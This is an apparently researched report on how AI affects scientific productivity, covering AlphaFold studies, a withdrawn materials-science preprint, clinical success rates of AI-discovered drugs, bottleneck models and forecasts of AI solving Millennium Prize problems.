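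Even when a study follows the same authors over time, adopters and non-adopters can differ at the time of adoption. A scientist who has just finished several experiments has more to write up, and may start using a language model for that reason. Adoption is also detectable only in a paper, so someone who has stopped publishing can never be counted as an adopter, and lowers the comparison group's average output if kept in it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity and that they have not shown cause and effect. They found an increase with every detection method and threshold they tried, though its size varied.

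The outcome is also a count of manuscripts, which doesn't measure how much science they contain. Polished prose used to be a weak sign of careful work but no longer is. Among papers with no sign of a language model, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers that a language model had probably helped to write, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

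The citations in these papers are some evidence against the idea that AI narrows science. After adopting AI, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average newer and no more famous than before. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, people who came to arXiv from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate than those who came from Google. These findings and that of Hao and colleagues could both be right, because scientists can cite a wider range of works without studying a wider range of problems.

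### AlphaFold's release as a natural experiment

The Bing comparison uses an event that scientists did not control. The release of AlphaFold 2 is a more important one. Working out a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. In July 2021, Google DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures at once, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. The predictions gave new information about some proteins but were largely redundant for others, and that difference did not depend on which scientists chose to use AI.

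*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that did not. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) looked for a break in the field's long-term trend. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold predicts with high confidence.

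| Study | What the researchers counted | Result after AlphaFold's release |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Papers about each protein, apart from those reporting its structure | Papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on solved ones |
| Sun and colleagues | The share of new experimental structures that are of novel proteins | The share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling |
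| Mohnen and Gans | Experimental structures deposited for each protein | For a fully covered protein, follow-up structures rose by 64%; first structures did not rise |

Hill and Stein compared growth rates because solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers each. Paper counts for the two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021. Afterwards, papers on unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold caused the change. Hill and Stein found no clear increase in early drug-discovery tests on the same proteins.

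The 16 to 25% estimate is a relative change, so it does not show that biology sped up. Suppose solved and unsolved proteins each get 100 papers a year, and scientists then move 10 of those papers from solved to unsolved proteins. The ratio of unsolved to solved becomes 110 to 90, an increase of 22%, although the total number of papers is unchanged. Hill and Stein therefore describe the result as a shift in the direction of research. The estimate is still much better evidence about cause and effect than the threefold gap between AI users and other scientists.

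All three studies suggest that AlphaFold has helped experimenters more than it has replaced them. Hill and Stein found that the number of experimental structures had not fallen. The most common technique, X-ray crystallography, is easier when researchers can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before 2021, they started this way about 40 percentage points more often when a similar protein's structure was known than when none was. By early 2024, the difference was under 10 points, because they could start from an AlphaFold prediction instead.

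The studies disagree about whether AlphaFold has led experimenters to study more novel proteins. Sun and colleagues estimate that by late 2024 the share of novel structures was 4.4 percentage points higher than the earlier downward trend would have predicted. They assume the decline would have continued without AlphaFold. They found no similar change in trend among papers that do not cite AlphaFold, which supports their view that AlphaFold caused the change. But scientists working on unfamiliar proteins also have more reason to use AlphaFold, so this comparison is also subject to the selection problem.

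Mohnen and Gans found that proteins solved for the first time tended to be similar to ones already solved, and that structures with entirely new shapes became less common. Experimenters instead produced more structures of known proteins in new positions or bound to other molecules. However, a comparison between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins would not detect an effect if AlphaFold encouraged work on all novel proteins equally. AlphaFold's effect on the novelty of experimental work is therefore still uncertain.

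In Sun and colleagues' model, whether an AI tool broadens research depends on how much it improves the chance of success on familiar and unfamiliar problems. If a tool raises that chance from 80% to 88% on familiar proteins and from 10% to 20% on unfamiliar ones, it makes unfamiliar proteins relatively more attractive to study, whereas a tool that helps only where data are already plentiful makes them less attractive. A single figure for how AI affects the breadth of science would therefore average over tools with opposite effects.

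### The materials study that MIT disavowed

For about six months, economists seemed to have the randomised trial that natural scientists lacked. In the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, first posted in November 2024, Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed to have studied 1,018 scientists at the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American firm. The firm had supposedly given its teams an AI tool for designing materials, in three waves starting in May 2022, with the order decided at random.

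The preprint reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work. Economists had been asking about each of these effects, and no other study had measured them all.

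Before any journal had published the preprint, two prominent economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it in the press. By then, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal had also covered it, and the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress had cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

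MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025, after Acemoglu and Autor reported concerns. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to withdraw the preprint and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. The Atlantic, which had also covered the work, reports that arXiv removed the preprint and that Toner-Rodgers had not responded to a request for comment.

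MIT has not published its review, citing student privacy, and its public statement does not explain what was wrong with the data. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer trained in materials science, argues that the data were probably invented. The writer doubted that a company would run such a large trial and then hand the results to one student. The reported staff also worked on an unusually even mix of materials, from metals to biomaterials, and almost every result was clean and statistically significant. The preprint reported measuring the novelty of all these materials on a single scale, which the writer considered implausible for such different substances. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but MIT's statement does not confirm the writer's conclusion.

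Forecasters who used the preprint's 44% figure should remove it rather than give it a low weight, because data of unknown origin are not even weak evidence of a 44% increase. If a forecaster averaged estimates of 10%, 15% and 44% for how much AI raises research output, removing the 44% would lower the average from 23% to 12.5%. The forecaster should also check where the other two estimates came from, since a report or expert survey from early 2025 may have relied on the same preprint.

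The preprint's withdrawal is not evidence that AI does not help materials scientists, so a forecaster should return to the estimate they would have made without the preprint and then add any independent evidence. A commenter on the blog post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* points out that materials-software companies had long claimed to cut the number of experiments by 50 to 70%, which would be an acceleration factor of 2 to 3.3. These are partly marketing claims, and they concern the number of experiments, not a whole laboratory's output, but they do not depend on the preprint.

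### Paper counts when writing is cheap

Even accurate records of how much scientists publish are becoming harder to interpret. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which it described as a stopgap in response to AI.

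Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). This may be because the limit applies to individuals and not to research groups, so five colleagues who take turns can still submit ten papers a month. Most scientists also write far fewer than two papers a month, so the limit does not affect them even if AI has doubled their output.

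If the number of papers doubles, scientists may have made twice as many discoveries, split the same number into smaller papers, or published much more trivial work. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a month, and 50 of them contain something that other scientists later build on. AI has made papers easier to write. If that adds 1,000 papers a month with nothing useful in them, the number of useful papers stays at 50, but a forecaster who counts papers would record a doubling of progress. Scientists might even be worse off, because they would have to search through twice as many papers to find the useful ones.

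The additional papers can also inflate citation counts. If each cites 40 earlier papers, total citations rise even when nobody has learned more, and an old paper can appear more influential than it would have five years ago. Comparing papers only with others from the same field and year removes some of this inflation, but topics that are easy to write about with AI still have an advantage.

Counting papers that used AI is no longer very informative. Liang, Manning, Zou and colleagues (2025) used changes in word frequencies to estimate how much text language models had modified up to September 2024. Their highest estimates were 22% for computer science and 9% for mathematics. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable,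 because the earlier estimates are inferred from wording and the later figure depends on what authors report. A disclosure may also cover anything from correcting grammar to finding the central idea of a proof.

Widespread use also weakens the comparisons that these studies depend on. When fewer than 1% of papers used AI, researchers could compare users with a large group of non-users. If most scientists now use it, those who do not may be unusual in other ways, such as being close to retirement or working with confidential data. Some apparent non-users will be people who used AI but edited its text thoroughly or did not disclose their use. A detector trained on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 may also miss the writing of newer models. Studying events like AlphaFold's release avoids much of this difficulty. Such events change what scientists know about some problems but not others, so researchers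 can compare the problems instead of the people.

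## Drug development and the limits set by slow steps

Every drug candidate has to pass a fixed series of tests, so drug development gives a clearer record of results than paper counts do. In the discovery stage, scientists choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. Trials in people then have three phases. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III tests it in 300 to 3,000.

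As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Phase I and II trials.

### Success rates by phase

In a first analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues screened the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Their success rates cover only the compounds with results. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind those rates.

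Average industry success rates for clinical trials differ between sources. For Phase I, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical rate of 40 to 65%, while the FDA's rough figure is 70%. For Phase II, the same review gives about 40% and the FDA gives 33%. The data company PitchBook's Phase II figure is 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

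| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Plausible range for the true rate | Industry averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 69–96% | 40–70% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% | 29–40% |

The Phase I advantage is probably not just luck. If the true success rate were 70%, a group of 24 drugs would have 21 or more successes only about 4% of the time. In Phase II, ten drugs are too few to tell whether the 40% success rate is better than average, as PitchBook treats it, or ordinary, as Jayatunga and colleagues do.

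*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference between the phases to what they test. Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II also tests the hypothesis that acting on the target will help patients. On this reading, AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at choosing targets. Bender and colleagues, cited in that review, suggest another explanation. Most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely however the molecule was designed. Comparing AI-designed and conventional molecules aimed at the same targets would help distinguish between the two explanations.

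A 2026 update makes a fairer comparison by setting small companies' AI programmes against other programmes at companies of similar size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than for the others. Phase II success rates were about the same in both groups, and too few drugs had completed Phase III to compare. Roland points out that if AI were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, which has not happened. However, the sample is relatively small, and success rates for the whole industry did not change.

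### What counts as "AI-discovered"

Jayatunga and colleagues' 75 compounds include molecules and vaccines found with AI, existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and conventional drugs aimed at targets that AI had identified. AI's contribution differs greatly among these groups. An existing drug already has a safety record, so its success in Phase I reveals little about AI's ability to design molecules. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the AI label inconsistently and that much of the outcome data comes from their own disclosures.

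The first approval may not clearly show how much AI contributed either. The FDA is due to decide in early 2027 on zasocitinib. The company Nimbus discovered the drug using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI's tracker lists it as the leading AI candidate, with a note that people dispute the label.

"Success" also needs a definition. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, but its developers then dropped it. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether success means completing the trial or moving on to the next phase. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-discovered compounds progress through clinical trials at about the same rate as other compounds.

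Other candidates faced doubts about whether they worked. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach was not very effective. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

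### Rentosertib from target to Phase III

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the drug that has gone furthest with AI involved in both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within about two to three years.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico identified TNIK as a target for treating fibrosis. A program called PandaOmics combined measurements from patients' tissue with networks of interacting genes and text from papers, trials and grant applications. Several algorithms then ranked genes as possible targets. The developers had checked these algorithms by training them on data from before a certain date and testing whether they could predict which targets drug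 companies pursued afterwards. This test doesn't measure how well the algorithms predict which targets will help patients.

The team limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that regulate other proteins, and filtered for novel targets that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first of five candidates. Scientists already knew that it was involved in several processes that drive fibrosis, but according to Ren and colleagues, nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

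A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket of known structure in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound well, but liver tissue broke them down quickly and they dissolved poorly, so the team modified them until it had a usable drug. The work took roughly 18 months, from the search for a target to the choice of a candidate. The drug was safe and tolerable in two Phase I trials, one in 78 healthy people.

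The Phase IIa trial gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, 17 patients received the placebo and 18 received each dose. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

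The 118.7 mL difference is encouraging, but it comes from 35 people in a trial designed mainly to test safety. The 60 mg group was also one of three groups given the drug. Even if the drug did nothing, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of them would do better than the placebo group, though usually by less than 118.7 mL. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver toxicity.

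Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in Phase III. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, describes a conventional trial in which 320 patients will receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks at about 50 sites. The company's timetable implies these steps:

| Step | Expected end | Months |
|---|---|---|
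| Enrolling 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Following the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| First results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Applying for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| FDA decision | September 2030 | 6 |

Enrolling the patients will take longer than finding the target and designing the molecule did. On this timetable, approval would come four years after the first dose. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

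### The bottleneck formula

If a step takes a share s of a project's total time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the denominator, 1 − s is the time the other steps still take and s/k is what remains of the faster step.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four years for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If discovery becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years and the whole project takes 8.4 years, which is only 1.43 times faster.

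| Change | New total | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery ten times faster | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| Discovery instant | 8.0 years | 1.50 |
| Trials and approval twice as fast | 8.0 years | 1.50 |
| Discovery ten times faster, the rest twice as fast | 4.4 years | 2.73 |

If trials and approval take twice as long as discovery, making them twice as fast saves as much time as making discovery instant. That split is realistic, since *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development.

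The estimate for rentosertib is similar. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come almost 11 years later. The stage that took Insilico 18 months usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. If AI accounts for the whole difference, it made discovery about three times faster and the whole project 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. Savings of this size are not yet typical. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* cites a study of AI-focused companies in which five of 15 candidates reached trials in under four years, compared with a historical average of five to six years.

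The formula also applies to academic research. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives an example where reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project. Making both steps 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Grants take 12 to 18 months to arrive, mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and ethics committees, legal agreements between universities and peer review add delays. Systems such as Co-Scientist and Robin mostly speed up the reading and hypothesis generation.

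The formula describes one project at a time, but a company could use faster discovery to start more projects, which would need more trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a slow toll booth that holds up a Ferrari as long as a Toyota, and cites the investor Bruce Booth's warning of "drug abundance". If a company has twice as many candidates but can still test only ten a year, it gains only if it can tell which ten are best. Roland reports that industry-wide development times grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, because trials and the gaps between them lengthened.

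### What a higher success rate is worth

AI could help more by preventing failures than by saving time. Let c₀ be the cost of finding a candidate, c₁, c₂ and c₃ the cost of putting one drug through each phase, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the chances of passing, with the FDA's decision included in p₃. The average cost per approved drug is then

(c₀ + c₁)/(p₁p₂p₃) + c₂/(p₂p₃) + c₃/p₃

In this example, which uses invented costs, discovery costs $20 million and the three trial phases cost $10 million, $30 million and $150 million. If drugs have a 50%, 32% and 50% chance of passing the three phases, 8% of those that enter trials win approval, close to the real figure of 7.9% in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Each approval then requires 12.5 candidates on average, of which 6.25 enter Phase II and two enter Phase III.

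| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $863 million | – |
| Discovery costs half as much | $738 million | 14% |
| Discovery is free | $613 million | 29% |
| Phase I success rises from 50% to 75% | $738 million | 14% |
| Phase II success rises from 32% to 48% | $675 million | 22% |
| Phase III success rises from 50% to 75% | $575 million | 33% |

Each of the last three rows raises one phase's success rate by half, and the saving grows with each phase because a late failure wastes everything the company has already spent on the drug. The Phase I improvement that AI companies report is therefore useful but the least valuable of the three. Choosing better targets would save much more by raising success in Phases II and III, but there is little evidence of that so far.

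The total in the example is close to a recent estimate of $879 million per drug, though older estimates reach $2.6 billion. According to ProMarket, clinical trials and their failures account for most of the $2.6 billion.

### Economists' models of AI in research

Economists ask the same question about science as a whole. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, treat research as a search through huge numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests. In their model, new knowledge appears at the rate

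Ȧ = ω · A · S, with ω = α · β · γ · δ

where A is existing knowledge, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. The four factors of ω are productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing.

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in ideas raises output tenfold even if testing stays the same. This is consistent with the bottleneck formula, which describes a different improvement, where AI produces the same ideas sooner but testing them takes just as long. Better ideas make each test more likely to succeed, so the laboratory gets more from the same amount of testing. This gain is also limited, since a success rate of 8% can rise at most 12.5-fold before it reaches 100%.

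Other models treat tasks as weak links, an idea associated with the economist Charles Jones. Research then depends heavily on the tasks that improve least, just as a chain breaks at its weakest link. A standard formula for combining tasks is

Y = (Σ sᵢ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where sᵢ is the weight of task i, xᵢ is how productive people are at it, and ρ describes how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If a task with a weight of one-third improves tenfold, the answer depends heavily on ρ:

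| ρ | How tasks combine | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task can fully replace another | 4.00 |
| Close to 0 | Partial replacement | 2.15 |
| −1 | Weak links (same as the bottleneck formula) | 1.43 |
| Very negative | Only the weakest task matters | 1.00 |

Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree about how much it will change science, because they assume different values of ρ. Drug development is close to the weak-link case, since no number of drug candidates can replace a Phase III trial.

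Agrawal and colleagues place their view between two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. If each project had to become ten times faster, the steps that AI cannot speed up could take no more than a tenth of the project's current length. Running more projects or choosing better ones would relax that condition. Amodei also discusses bottlenecks.

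Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise economy-wide productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Pessimists often cite this estimate, but it leaves out AI's effects on scientific research, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to be large within a decade. The 2026 proofs count against that assumption in mathematics. The assumption is more plausible in medicine, where a drug that scientists start looking for today could easily take more than ten years to reach patients.

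Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain important for about the next ten years, particularly where data are scarce. They would consider a rise in long-term growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational. At 4%, the economy would double in about 18 years instead of 35.

### Could AI shorten the slow steps?

The bottleneck formula holds the other steps fixed, but AI could change those too. Davis Plüss (2026) reports in *AI’s next pharma challenge* that drug companies are betting on AI to fix slow and expensive trials. Enrolment is an obvious place to start because it takes 26 of the 48 months in rentosertib's Phase III timetable. If software that matches patients to trials halved that time, the drug could reach patients 13 months sooner.

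The year of treatment is harder to shorten, because doctors need to see whether the drug keeps working. A blood test that predicted later lung function could replace some of the wait, but researchers would first need long trials to show that it was reliable. AI can also propose new uses for drugs that doctors already prescribe, as Robin did with ripasudil, so developers can rely on existing safety data.

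A more ambitious proposal is to predict which drugs will fail before testing them in people. Enikos' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «δοκιμάζει» φάρμακα σε εικονικούς ασθενείς* (2026) describes companies that run virtual clinical trials, including BioinvestGPT, which correctly predicted the failure of Novartis's experimental drug del-desiran. One correct prediction is weak evidence, because someone who predicted failure for every drug entering Phase I would be right about 92% of the time.

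Such software would also have to avoid rejecting good drugs. Suppose that, in the cost example above, it screened drugs before Phase II and stopped half of those that would fail there, but also a tenth of those that would pass. The cost per approved drug would fall by less than 2%, because the company would have to find and test more candidates to replace the good ones the software rejected. If the software never rejected a good drug, the cost would fall by about 7%, and fewer patients would take drugs that do not work.

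Money and organisation would speed up some slow steps more than better models would. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It achieved this largely by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman argues that universities and funders could similarly speed up academic science by approving studies, grants and data agreements faster.

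## Forecasts so far and how they have fared

Forecasts of AI's effect on science have come from trends in test scores, surveys of experts, AI companies and, more recently, AI models. Most of these forecasts have deadlines between 2027 and 2050, so it is too early to score them. Forecasts about mathematics are the main exception, because the 2026 proofs came years before most forecasters expected them.

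### Extending benchmark trends

The research group Epoch AI published the most detailed extrapolation in September 2025, in a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes the best score on each benchmark at each date, rescales it so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and fits an S-shaped curve:

score(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k describes how quickly it rises. If models solve 20% of a benchmark's problems one year and 50% the next, the curve predicts 80% a year later and 94% the year after that.

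The method is much less reliable when scores are low. Suppose models solve three of 300 problems one year and six the next. The curve predicts that they will reach 50% in another 5.5 years. If they had solved nine the second year, the prediction would be 3.1 years. Three extra problems, which could easily be luck, would bring the date forward by more than two years.

Epoch AI used this method to estimate that models could solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard math questions with short answers, as early as 2027. It expected them to solve benchmarks of open-ended biology questions by 2030, with large uncertainty. It had no curve for proving important new theorems, because no systematic benchmark existed. It cited proving such theorems as an example of a task on which models had not yet improved much with more computing power, but judged it "plausible" that AI would prove substantive results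 on its own before 2030.

That judgement was right, and the proofs came early in the period it covered. But the extrapolation itself did not predict them. Epoch AI mainly pictured AI in mathematics as an assistant that finds relevant results, fills in sketched arguments and translates proofs into formal code. A forecaster who relied only on the fitted curves would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

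The report claimed more broadly that by 2030 "anything physical" in research would have advanced proportionally less than anything digital. The evidence so far supports this. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in one day, while the Phase III trial of rentosertib needs about 26 months just to enrol its patients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds a gap in several sciences between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test.

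Epoch AI also thought it unlikely that AI would lead to approved drugs by 2030, because the drugs that regulators will approve by then were already in development. No approval has contradicted this yet, but one could if the FDA approves zasocitinib or rentosertib on schedule. Zasocitinib might not count against the forecast, since Epoch AI acknowledges that AI-enabled drugs arguably exist already if the definition includes older methods.

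It also predicts that AI assistants will raise researchers' productivity by at least 10 to 20% on work outside the laboratory. The figure comes from trials with software engineers. Nobody can score the prediction for scientists without a randomised trial in natural science, and there hasn't been one yet.

### What experts expected in mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* collected forecasts about AI in science from 277 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. It also surveyed 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

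One question asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040:

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Chance at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 46% |

The last column is a baseline that assumes people keep solving the problems at the past rate. They solved one of the seven in the 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes, a rate of 4% a year. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost identical to this baseline. In effect, the experts expected solutions to arrive at the old pace until 2030, with AI contributing to all of them, and faster only after that.

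OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. If the experts' 10% chance for 2027 is spread evenly over the period, they gave a solution that soon about a 4% chance. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later.

When an event given a 10% chance happens, forecasters who gave it a higher chance deserve more credit, but the 10% forecast may still have been reasonable, because one in ten such events should happen. The most optimistic tenth of experts put the chance for 2027 at about 45% or more, which is at least about 4.5 times the median expert's 10%.

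The optimists among the respondents came much closer than the pessimists to anticipating how AI solved Navier–Stokes. Several pessimists doubted that language models could produce the new concepts such a problem requires, and some thought it would need an entirely new type of AI. One wrote that current AI did not seem capable of such creative mathematics "at all". Optimists stressed that software can check mathematics, and expected modest improvements in language models to be enough, especially with tools such as Lean.

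### When does a problem count as solved?

It is still uncertain whether LEAP's question about 2027 will resolve as "yes". Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a "yes" requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to credibly report by the deadline that a solution exists and that AI either found it or substantially helped people find it. Otherwise, the question resolves as "no".

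When people solve a problem with AI help, five mathematicians in the field decide whether the help was substantial. A majority must agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Optimistic respondents tended to count any meaningful speedup as substantial help, while pessimistic ones applied the stricter wording. Two people with identical views about AI could therefore give very different forecasts.

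The Riemann proof would test this wording. Levent Alpöge credits the idea to Claude, and the mathematicians would have to judge whether people would have found it anyway. That seems unlikely after more than 160 years without a proof.

Respondents also disagreed about whether the prize's waiting period mattered. The forecasting question requires a report that a solution exists, not an award. The institute must wait at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, and in the only case so far the wait was more than seven years. Many pessimists argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet, so they were partly forecasting when a prize would be awarded.

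They may still be right for 2027. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treats Navier–Stokes as resolved, but a magazine's judgement does not settle the LEAP question. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the prizes were still unclaimed on 3 December and that OpenAI would not seek one. If the institute says nothing official until two years after OpenAI's announcement, its report will come in September 2028 at the earliest, and the same proof would make the answer "no" for 2027 and "yes" for 2030.

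The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the answer is "no" but 0.81 if it is "yes", far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster says that the Millennium question did not feel harder than others, but that its true difficulty depends on how accurate people turn out to be. For this question, difficulty in that sense also depends on when a mathematical institute issues a statement.

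Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had asked similar questions with different rules. isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked whether AI would solve the next problem, whenever that happened. clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a deadline of July 2025. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

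| Question | Forecast before the 2026 proofs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| clearthis and Caracoa: AI solution before July 2025? | 1% | No |
| isinlor: next problem solved by AI? | 38% | Probably yes |
| LEAP: AI solution or substantial help by end of 2027? | 10% | Depends on the Clay Institute |
| Metaculus: date of an independent, peer-reviewed AI solution? | Median of December 2035 | Depends on a journal and on the meaning of "independently" |

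The 1% forecast was good, though the deadline was so close that it required little insight. The median forecast of December 2035 now looks about nine years too late, unless the independence requirement excludes OpenAI's proof. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic, but they did steer the work. Only 17 people had answered this question, so their median is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

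### Expert forecasts for drugs and papers

The LEAP experts also forecast what share of revenue from newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. Their median forecasts were 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The superforecasters agreed with them about the near future but gave 45% for 2040, while the public gave 15%.

The 2027 figure covers drugs the FDA approves in 2026 or 2027. The agency approves about 50 a year, so 1.6% of revenue is roughly what one or two average drugs would earn. Zasocitinib could bring the share above zero, but a drug usually earns only a small part of its eventual revenue in its first year, so the forecast looks slightly too high. One very successful drug could change that.

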